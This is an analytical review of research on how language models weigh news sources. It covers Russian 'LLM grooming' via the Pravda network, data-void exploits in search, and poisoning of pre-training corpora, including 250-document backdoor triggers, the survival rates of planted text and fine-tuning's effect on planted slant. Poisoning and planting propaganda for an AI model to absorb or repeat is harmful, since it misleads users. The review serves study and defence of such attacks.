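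The model next trained on new definitions from both sources, this time without questions and answers. It then answered questions about the new code names better when the first source had defined them. Only the sources' earlier track records could explain the difference.

The effect was small, though it grew with model size. When asked directly whom a code name stood for, the model did better with definitions from a third source it had never seen than with those from the reliable one, which is hard to explain. Also, few real outlets are always right or always wrong. The experiment shows that a model can learn to favour a source without anyone telling it to, but it doesn't show that pre-training on the web teaches this well.

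Later research added real source labels to training documents. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up biographies and found that the models stored considerably more knowledge when useful documents began with a domain name such as wikipedia.org. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a way to do this with ordinary web text. Each document begins with its domain name for the first 90% of pre-training but not for the last 10%, so that the finished model also works without it.

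Two other studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses made pre-training faster, but quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other labels can also help if they are detailed enough. With detailed topic and format labels, a model trained on 80 billion tokens beat a baseline trained on 100 billion. A web address is a very detailed label, which would explain why it helped when broad scores did not.

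A web address could help a model predict a propaganda site's text just as much as a newspaper's, so a model that learns faster with addresses has not necessarily learned which sources to believe.

### Two pages that disagree

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models choose between conflicting web pages. They collected real pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and showed each model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". They measured each paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

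Relevance to the question mattered more than signs of reliability. Adding a sentence that only identified the question the text was about raised a paragraph's win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered it. The models didn't see the web addresses, so the test measured the effect of a page's text but not of its publisher's reputation. The models are also old, and GPT-4, the strongest of the five, already lacked the strong correlation between relevance and win rate that the others showed.

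Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did show models the source. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, places and events that differed in one detail, and asked 13 open models which version was right. The measure was how far naming the sources moved the model's answer:

$$\text{shift}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named}).$$

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 62% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the shift is 12 percentage points. The facts were fictional, so the models had no stored answers.

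Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users least. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. But repetition could reverse the ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. When the table appeared once under two users' names, the models favoured the government's. Repeating the text therefore mattered more than the number of people behind the claim.

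This is a serious weakness for news, because a search can return the same rumour on several sites that copied it from one another. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model and adding an instruction about credibility cut the effect by up to 79%. The experiment used short multiple-choice answers without step-by-step reasoning, so a current chatbot might detect the copying more often. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) offers some support for that. When the evidence conflicted, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave less weight to paraphrases than to separate documents, while smaller models sometimes gave paraphrases more weight.

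Schuster and colleagues' tables contained nothing that showed which version was right. Most of the models still chose one most of the time, even though "Can't be answered" was an option.

### The name on the article

A real outlet's reputation can influence a model more than the article's content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. Twelve models chose one article per event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped.

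Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so the name affected the choice as well as the text. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. The smaller models showed weaker preferences. None of the twelve models was a leading commercial one (the largest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1 mini), and choosing one article is a simpler task than writing an answer from several.

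The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. The counts don't distinguish praise from criticism, so training text could still be the cause. Fine-tuning also matters, since two models built from the same Llama base model had very different preferences.

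An opinion's supposed author can also affect how much a model agrees with it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on subjects such as healthcare, Taiwan and the war in Ukraine. They presented the same statement either without an author or with an invented one, such as "a person from China" or another language model.

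When no author was given for the statements, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. On international politics, it fell by 24 points for DeepSeek's model and 14 for Grok 2, but by less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

One of Germani and Spitale's examples suggests something more complicated than what they call an anti-Chinese bias. DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's claim to the island. The label moved the model closer to the Chinese government's position, which is hard to describe as distrust of China. On the war in Gaza, the same model agreed slightly more when the author was described as Chinese.

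### How models rate news outlets

Models can also rate an outlet directly. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and compared their ratings with NewsGuard's. The models identified 85–97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini wrongly rated 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

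Models wrongly rated reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may misclassify legitimate conservative journalism that uses words similar to those on conspiracy sites. That would explain the errors without any partisan aim, though conservative outlets would still lose readers.

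The models may have relied more on a site's reputation than on the content of its homepage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 when given only a site's web address and 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with only the address and 0.79 with the homepage. A model that works this way will struggle to judge a new local paper, or an old one that has changed owners.

Ordinary readers are not clearly better than models at judging credibility. When 50 Italian volunteers rated Italian news sites using a fixed procedure, their ratings did not meaningfully match NewsGuard's. Clear criteria can help models, however. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) reports sizeable improvements when prompts included the criteria that professional fact-checkers use.

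### The PolitiFact test

If models judge sources imperfectly, a developer could choose the sources for them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked fifteen models to reproduce verdicts by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous). The main comparison covered 6,137 claims.

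The score was macro F1. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of that label that match PolitiFact's, and recall $R$ is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model finds. The label's score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels. In its best setting, for example, GPT-4o was right every time it answered "Pants on Fire" but found only 64% of those claims, which gives 0.78 for that label.

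Each model answered from stored knowledge, and some also had web search. In another condition, the researchers gave the models six summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles.

| Model | Stored knowledge | Web search | Curated summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
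| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Reasoning models did little better from memory, and the best, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.38. Because the scale is fine, these scores understate how well the models can tell true claims from false ones. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to separate true from false.

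Search helped the OpenAI models a great deal but didn't help the Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. This suggests that the Gemini models' searches rarely ran or found little useful information. All these models are now old, and current chatbots search much better.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning. The table seems to support this, but a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its label. Every curated summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries included the one for the claim being checked 98% of the time. GPT-4o's search had a similar advantage, since it linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

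The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can find and follow a trusted verdict, but weak evidence that they can reach a verdict themselves from good reporting. Using summaries without the verdicts would have tested the second ability. The difference matters most for new claims that no fact-checker has examined yet.

According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, NewsGuard rates nearly 99% of the sources that the OpenAI models found on their own as generally credible. The sources also leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded, in the sense that Democrats shared them on Twitter more than Republicans did. This measure describes a site's audience and not necessarily its articles. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar tilt in ChatGPT and Claude, which cited *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN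 far more than Fox News or the *New York Post*.

### Who decides what is credible?

Whoever chooses sources for a model has to decide which ones deserve trust. NewsGuard's journalists score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, and a site needs 60 points to pass. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists the criteria, which include whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and discloses its owners.

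The advantage of such ratings is that they apply the same public criteria to every site, so an outlet can dispute its score by pointing to a correction or an ownership page. The ratings also don't seem to be peculiar to one company. DeVerna and colleagues got largely the same results when they repeated their analysis of citations with a list that combines several raters' scores, although raters can agree because they share a slant.

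Conservative critics in the United States accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets. There is some evidence that experts rate such outlets lower. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), journalism experts and scientists both gave articles from right-leaning publications low ratings on average, and the journalists gave centrist publications high ones. The experts' politics or the quality of the articles could explain these ratings. Checking a random sample of factual claims from each outlet, without telling the checkers where the claims came from, would help separate the two explanations.

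The dispute also affects how to interpret Loru and colleagues' results, which treat NewsGuard's ratings as correct. The models rate right-leaning sites even lower than NewsGuard does, so if NewsGuard's ratings of those sites are too low, the models are more slanted than the results suggest. If NewsGuard's ratings are too high, some of the model ratings counted as errors may be accurate.

Even a fair rating covers a whole outlet, so it can't identify individual false stories, such as the one *The Telegraph* carried about Chinese cargo planes. It is also a weak guide to slant, since accurate reporting can be one-sided.

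No ranking of sources suits every country. Putting government agencies first, as the models in Schuster and colleagues' study did, is reasonable for an official election result in Norway but dangerous where the government dictates news coverage. When good sources disagree about a figure, a chatbot can give both numbers and name who reported each, so its answer depends less on a hidden ranking.

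## Propaganda planted for chatbots to find

Models can treat copies of one rumour as several sources, so anyone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim has a reason to publish it many times. Researchers suspect that the Pravda network does this for Russia. Its websites, about 150 in all, republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. (The older site Pravda.ru is separate.) Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

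The sites have few human readers. NewsGuard reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that one of the English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year and suspects that the articles are meant for machines to read. It calls this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

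Dougan's boast shows intent, but it is weak evidence of success. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. They disagree with NewsGuard about what the network has achieved. Its articles could enter training data and change what models learn, or a chatbot could find them through search and repeat their claims. A company can block a site to stop its chatbot from citing it, but blocking doesn't remove a claim the model has already learned.

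### Three audits, three rates

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their responses. It had asked each chatbot about 15 of these claims in its usual three ways, from neutral to malicious. Of the 450 responses, 48% debunked the claim and 18% were non-answers. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real. There was no ban, and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

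NewsGuard called the chatbots "infected", but its counts support that word less than the 33% figure suggests. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, and some of those debunked it. So at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Two of the chatbots never show their sources, which may explain many of the missing links. The network also produces no original content, so a chatbot can pick up the same claims elsewhere.

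Where the chatbots cited Pravda, search is usually a better explanation than pre-training. Four of them repeated a story that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. One cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. That was too little time for a chatbot to be pre-trained on the article and released.

Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern on 22 April 2025. They used 13 prompts in English, five adapted from NewsGuard's, and four copies of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of these used the link to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but about a third presented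 Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the think tank ISD, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with questions in five languages on five topics about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that the study attributed to the Russian state. These sources included official channels, state-controlled outlets such as RT and sites with hidden ties to the state. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network.

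| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Answers | 450 from 10 chatbots | 416 from 4 chatbots | 300 from 4 chatbots |
| Subject of the prompts | 15 false claims | Known false claims, broad and narrow | 5 topics about the war |
| Main result | 33% repeated the claim | 5% supported the claim | 18% cited a Russian state-linked source |
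| Links to Pravda | 56 answers (12%) | 34 answers (8%) | 2 links |

The 18% counts answers that cited Russian state-linked sources, whether or not the answers were accurate. A chatbot asked about the main obstacles to peace, for example, could reasonably cite the Kremlin for Russia's position. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% for questions that demanded material to support one, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. Russian outlets publish a lot of the kind of material that this last group of questions requested.

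NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues report much closer figures for links to Pravda (12% and 8%) than for false answers (33% and 5%). The gap in false answers probably has several causes. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included smaller ones such as Pi, which had the worst score in its audit that August. NewsGuard also scored answers more strictly, counting an answer that repeats a claim "only with a caveat" as misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's written rules don't fully support this accusation, since they count an answer as a debunk if it labels the claim misinformation, but a hedged answer could be scored differently in the two studies.

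They also object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor a coding scheme, and that some prompts were obscure and designed to get around safety filters. NewsGuard confirms in its description of its method that some of the requests to spread a claim included instructions for getting around the filters. It responds to the complaint about unpublished material by saying that it has given researchers newer claims and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to look for the same weakness, but not to check the original 33%.

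NewsGuard usually attributes failed replications to timing, and an informal retest by UTS (2025), an Australian university, is consistent with this. In November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the Truth Social and effigy stories and linked to fact-checkers. However, two prompts are weak evidence, and timing is a less convincing explanation for the older claims in NewsGuard's sample, which covered material the network had spread since 2022.

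### When nothing better exists

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids. If a question concerns an obscure detail that only Pravda has published, the chatbot may cite Pravda even if it has not learned to prefer Pravda over other sources.

Their evidence is the pattern of links across the 13 prompts:

- Three prompts concerned broad claims that major outlets had already debunked. None of the 96 answers linked to Pravda.
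- The five prompts adapted from NewsGuard produced 14 links in 160 answers.
- Five prompts closely matched narrow Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They produced 20 links in 160 answers.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, the links should have appeared across all three groups. The pattern is what a data void would produce, but it comes from only 13 prompts. Repeating a prompt added little information, because most of the chatbots gave nearly the same result each time. Copilot also supplied almost all the links, so the pattern may reflect Copilot's search more than chatbots in general.

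Links are a poor test of whether a model absorbed propaganda in pre-training, because it could repeat a false claim learned that way without citing a source. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood but provided hardly any of the Pravda links. Those answers could have come from training, other web pages or guessing, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out guessing.

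NewsGuard has moved closer to the other side of this argument. Sadeghi (2025), who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, agrees in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots do well on heavily reported events and badly where reliable coverage is thin. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. But Sadeghi argues that propagandists deliberately fill the gaps in coverage. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Almost nothing else online mentioned that name, and several chatbots repeated the story.

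Grooming and data voids can therefore both be part of the same explanation. A propagandist plants a page on a subject where a void leaves it without competition. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially. The remaining disagreement is about how often this affects ordinary users, who would have to ask about the obscure detail.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics on which reliable information was scarce or absent, published harmless invented content about each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. In 149 answers the chatbot cited or used the content, and only 26.8% of those included a warning or a hedge. About 22% of all answers therefore cited or used it without either. Pages that search engines could not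 easily discover never appeared.

Chatbots sometimes cited or used the planted content even when the question was sceptical, but they were then more likely to warn that the source was doubtful. Among answers that cited or used the content, 41% of those to sceptical questions included a warning, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions. A user who already doubts a story is therefore more likely to be warned about the source.

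The models could not have learned these claims in training, so the experiment shows that planted text can reach an answer through search alone. It doesn't show how often this happens with news. Every question used the planted terms or ideas, as if the user had already heard the rumour, and Guerra and colleagues did not run the same test on well-covered topics. They also planted only one page per topic, and a campaign with many sites might succeed more often.

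Data voids also affect search engines, where researchers first described them. In NPR's comparison, search engines failed more often than chatbots. But an ordinary results page lets the user see that only a few strange sites mention Jepp Hansen, while a chatbot's summary can hide this.

Smaller languages probably have more voids. Sadeghi cites tests by *The Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Maristany de las Casas found little difference among English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but all five languages have a large press. Alyukov and colleagues tested only English, so the low rates they found may not hold for questions asked in Finnish.

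Blocking known propaganda sites is the simplest defence for search, but the same stories also appear on other sites. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated its stories from other Russian propaganda sites. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Mainstream outlets can also carry the material. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked pages.

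Checking the text of each page works better, but not well enough to rely on. The best language model in that study had an F1 score of 0.73 for finding pages that supported propaganda claims. Smaller models often misclassified pages that only discussed a claim as endorsing it, so a filter built on them would also remove fact-checks. Alyukov and colleagues would prefer that reliable outlets fill the voids. That would remove the cause, but journalists can't write about a fabricated story before it appears.

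### Planted text in the training corpus

The training route is harder to observe. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab concludes that this "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" about Russian foreign policy, but its evidence doesn't establish that.

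To see whether a model had memorised such text, DFRLab gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and let it continue. Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so DFRLab used other Russian material instead. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article with a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

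A model therefore does not necessarily memorise a text just because it is in the archive. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or its pages may have appeared too few times in training for the model to repeat them. Even the RT result shows only that the model had stored the article. A fine-tuned chatbot that has memorised a false claim word for word may use the memorised text to debunk it.

Much of the alarm about planted training text rests on the finding that 250 documents can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents but failed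 with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models much harder to attack.

Planting a false political belief differs from teaching a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The phrase was rare, so no other documents taught the model a different response to it, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. An enormous number of documents contradict a false claim about who started the war in Ukraine, and people ask about the war in ordinary words. DFRLab cites the study as proof that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large models, but Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. An invented name such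 as Jepp Hansen may be more like the trigger phrase, since little other text mentions it, but nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a false claim about such a name.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish behaviour would survive realistic fine-tuning. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a later attempt to plant a more complex behaviour. When planted text made up 0.01% of the corpus or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all stages of training. Those results each come from a single training run, but they suggest that more complex behaviours need more planted text.

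Planted text must also get into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that an outsider adds to other people's websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found that 3.4% had a place for such text. In a simulation on copies of those pages, 71.9% of the added text survived the software that extracts a page's main content. Of that, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, the OLMo 3 corpus. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the corpus is the product:

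$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues note that this exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is generous to the attacker, who would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13% of it.

The filters screen for general quality and language, and pages with their original text passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the low survival rate doesn't show that the filters recognised the planted text. The estimate also comes from one public set of filters, and companies may use stricter ones. It doesn't apply directly to Pravda, which publishes on its own sites. A developer can remove those sites by their addresses, as Bergmanis and colleagues did for Tilde's model, but that method doesn't work for text scattered over other people's pages.

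Graf and colleagues then trained small models on corpora with planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This is closer to a political opinion than gibberish is. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus:

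| Weights in the model | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Planted text shifted all the base models by about the same amount, but ordinary fine-tuning on data without planted text removed more than 85% of the effect in the two largest. This is evidence against DFRLab's statement that only a full retraining can repair a contaminated model. Small amounts of planted text can still do harm, however. When it made up only 0.001% of the training data, the largest base model shifted by 11.2 points, and 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning.

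Pravda's 40,000 pages would make up about 0.002% of a monthly Common Crawl release of 2 billion pages, even if the release included all of them. They also cover many stories, whereas all the planted text in each of Graf and colleagues' models pushed a single preference. Pravda's effect on any one belief should therefore be smaller than in those models, unless nobody else has written about the story. State media that isn't aimed at chatbots can make up a far larger share of a corpus, such as 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX.

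Commercial models are much larger than any in the table, and the decline with size may not hold for them. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research in which hidden triggers survived safety training better in larger models, although the researchers had inserted those triggers after pre-training.

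## Tests that separate training text from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference from the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained. They could measure the effect because they controlled both the corpus and the fine-tuning. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot see only the finished model, so they need a way to change one part of the process and keep the rest the same.

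A little notation makes the problem exact. Let $S(c,f)$ be the slant of a model that a developer pre-trained on corpus $c$ and then gave fine-tuning $f$, with $f=0$ for the base model. The effect of fine-tuning and the effect of the corpus are then two different subtractions:

$$S(c,f)-S(c,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad S(c_1,f)-S(c_2,f).$$

Fine-tuning and training text can each cause a large shift in a model's answers, so measuring one effect does not reveal the size of the other. The effect of the training text may also depend on the fine-tuning that follows, in which case no single percentage describes how much of the slant came from each.

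| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference can show | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base or fine-tuned model | Training corpus | Fine-tuning changes the answers | Base models respond poorly to direct questions |
| Text in further pre-training | Starting model, later fine-tuning | Certain text can cause a slant | Text that comes last may have extra influence |
| Fine-tuning data | Base model | Certain examples can cause a slant | Datasets also differ in style and length |
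| Language of the prompt | Weights | Tendencies differ between languages | Translation, or fine-tuning that varies by language |
| Search on or off | Weights, question | Retrieved pages change the answers | The company may change the prompt or model too |
| System prompt on or off | Weights, question | Instructions change the answers | Hidden text or filters may remain |

Switching off search, as Suzgun and colleagues did, does not change the model's weights. It can show that an error came from stored knowledge, but not which stage of training introduced it. Removing a system prompt cannot identify the stage either.

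### Seven base models and their fine-tuned versions

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that slant comes from training text. It compares seven open base models with the fine-tuned version that each developer released. The developers were Mistral in France, Meta and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI in China. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights each.

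Each prompt described a conflict between two countries. In one example, a country's military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second calls the intrusion deliberate. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. The test covered all 28 pairs of eight countries. Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the names and the roles of aggressor and defender, and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

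The main results use 31 of the study's 79 scenarios. A model that favours China should name China when asked which side is more justified, and its opponent when asked which is less justified. The study therefore kept a scenario only if the two questions gave opposite results in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. With a 50% cut-off, 75 scenarios qualify and the effects point the same way, so the selection probably did not create them.

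The score is the log-odds of choosing China,

$$L=\ln P(\text{China})-\ln P(\text{other country}),$$

averaged over scenarios and opponents, so that 0 is neutral. In English, six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15. Bladon and Bent call this near neutral, which is generous at the lower end, since −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. That score belongs to Mistral's base model, which gave almost no probability to either permitted answer. The other five lay between −0.47 and −0.15.

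Fine-tuning moved six of the seven model families in the direction the paper associates with their makers. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest towards China (+3.06), followed by Zhipu's GLM 4 (+1.36) and Baichuan 2 (+0.42). The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. The exception was the fourth Chinese model, 01.AI's Yi 1.5, which moved slightly away from China (−0.25).

Qwen went from −0.15 to +2.91. In odds, that is

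$$e^{-0.15}\approx 0.86\quad\text{to}\quad e^{2.91}\approx 18.4,\qquad\text{a ratio of}\quad e^{3.06}\approx 21.3.$$

Bladon and Bent describe an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where Qwen ended up. The shift itself is about 21-fold.

Qwen is also the only one of the four Chinese models that clearly favoured China after fine-tuning. Baichuan and GLM finished close to zero, and Yi finished at −0.72. For the Western models, "the maker's direction" means only away from China, not loyalty to the home country. Mistral's fine-tuned model, for example, was unfavourable to France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45).

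Several checks support the Qwen result. Qwen's preference was about as strong on trade and border disputes as on sovereignty and nuclear weapons. A neutrality instruction in the system prompt weakened the preference but did not remove it. On the "more justifiably" question, the score fell from 3.09 to 1.37. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so what it learned about real disputes can't fully explain the preference.

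In written answers, however, the preference nearly disappeared. When Bladon and Bent asked Qwen to explain its reasoning briefly before choosing, it picked China only about half the time and tended to pick whichever country was labeled B. Some preference for China remained in the probabilities, but the score was 0.84, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Someone reading Qwen's answers would see far less slant than the figure of 18 to 1 suggests.

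### How much the comparison can prove

Seven families are few. If each were equally likely to move in either direction, the chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one would be

$$2\times\frac{7+1}{2^7}=0.125,$$

which is too high to rule out luck by the usual standard of 0.05. Bladon and Bent also report a t-test, which takes the size of each shift into account and gives p = 0.032.

Both tests include GLM 4, although Bladon and Bent set its base model aside when they called the other base models near neutral. GLM's base model scored −1.47, and fine-tuning made its attitudes to different countries more alike, the opposite of its effect on the other models. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already trained the "base" model on chatbot-style data. Without GLM, the sign test gives p = 0.22 and the t-test about 0.07, so the pattern across makers is suggestive at best. The evidence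 that fine-tuning changed Qwen is much stronger, because Qwen's shift is several times the margin of error.

Gupta and colleagues note that fine-tuned models helped filter and write the pre-training data for Qwen's base model, so that model isn't purely a product of web text either.

A harder problem, which Bladon and Bent acknowledge, is that a base model might have preferences that a forced choice does not bring out. The preferences their test found after fine-tuning could have existed before it and become visible only once the model had learned to answer questions.

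In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The fine-tuned model summarised the arguments on both sides. A base model that gives partisan answers on both sides can have an average slant near zero even if no single answer is neutral.

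In earlier work, Tam found a direction in the fine-tuned model's internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic tweets, and made the model's text more partisan by pushing its activity along that direction. Fine-tuning had evidently not removed the partisan patterns. But because the direction comes from the fine-tuned model, the base model's scores along it can't be read as left or right. The study also covers only one model family.

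Fine-tuning made answers more balanced in Tam's open-ended test but made most models less neutral in Bladon and Bent's forced-choice test. Fine-tuning often teaches a model to present both sides, which a forced choice doesn't allow, so both results could hold for the same model.

Researchers can also look inside the base model, as Gupta and colleagues did for sycophancy and similar weaknesses. They took prompts on which a fine-tuned model had either followed a misleading cue or resisted it, fed them to the base model, and tested whether its internal activity separated the two groups. They repeated the test without the cue to check whether the groups differed only in difficulty. In four of the five model families, the cue improved the separation by 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those base models apparently had little hidden sycophancy for fine-tuning to bring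 out. The same method could show whether Qwen's base model had a hidden preference for China.

### Countries, policies and governments

Two findings, by contrast, suggest that training text is a source of slant. Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on policy correspond closely to those in their training text. Waight and colleagues found that further pre-training on state-scripted news made a model's answers more favourable to China's government.

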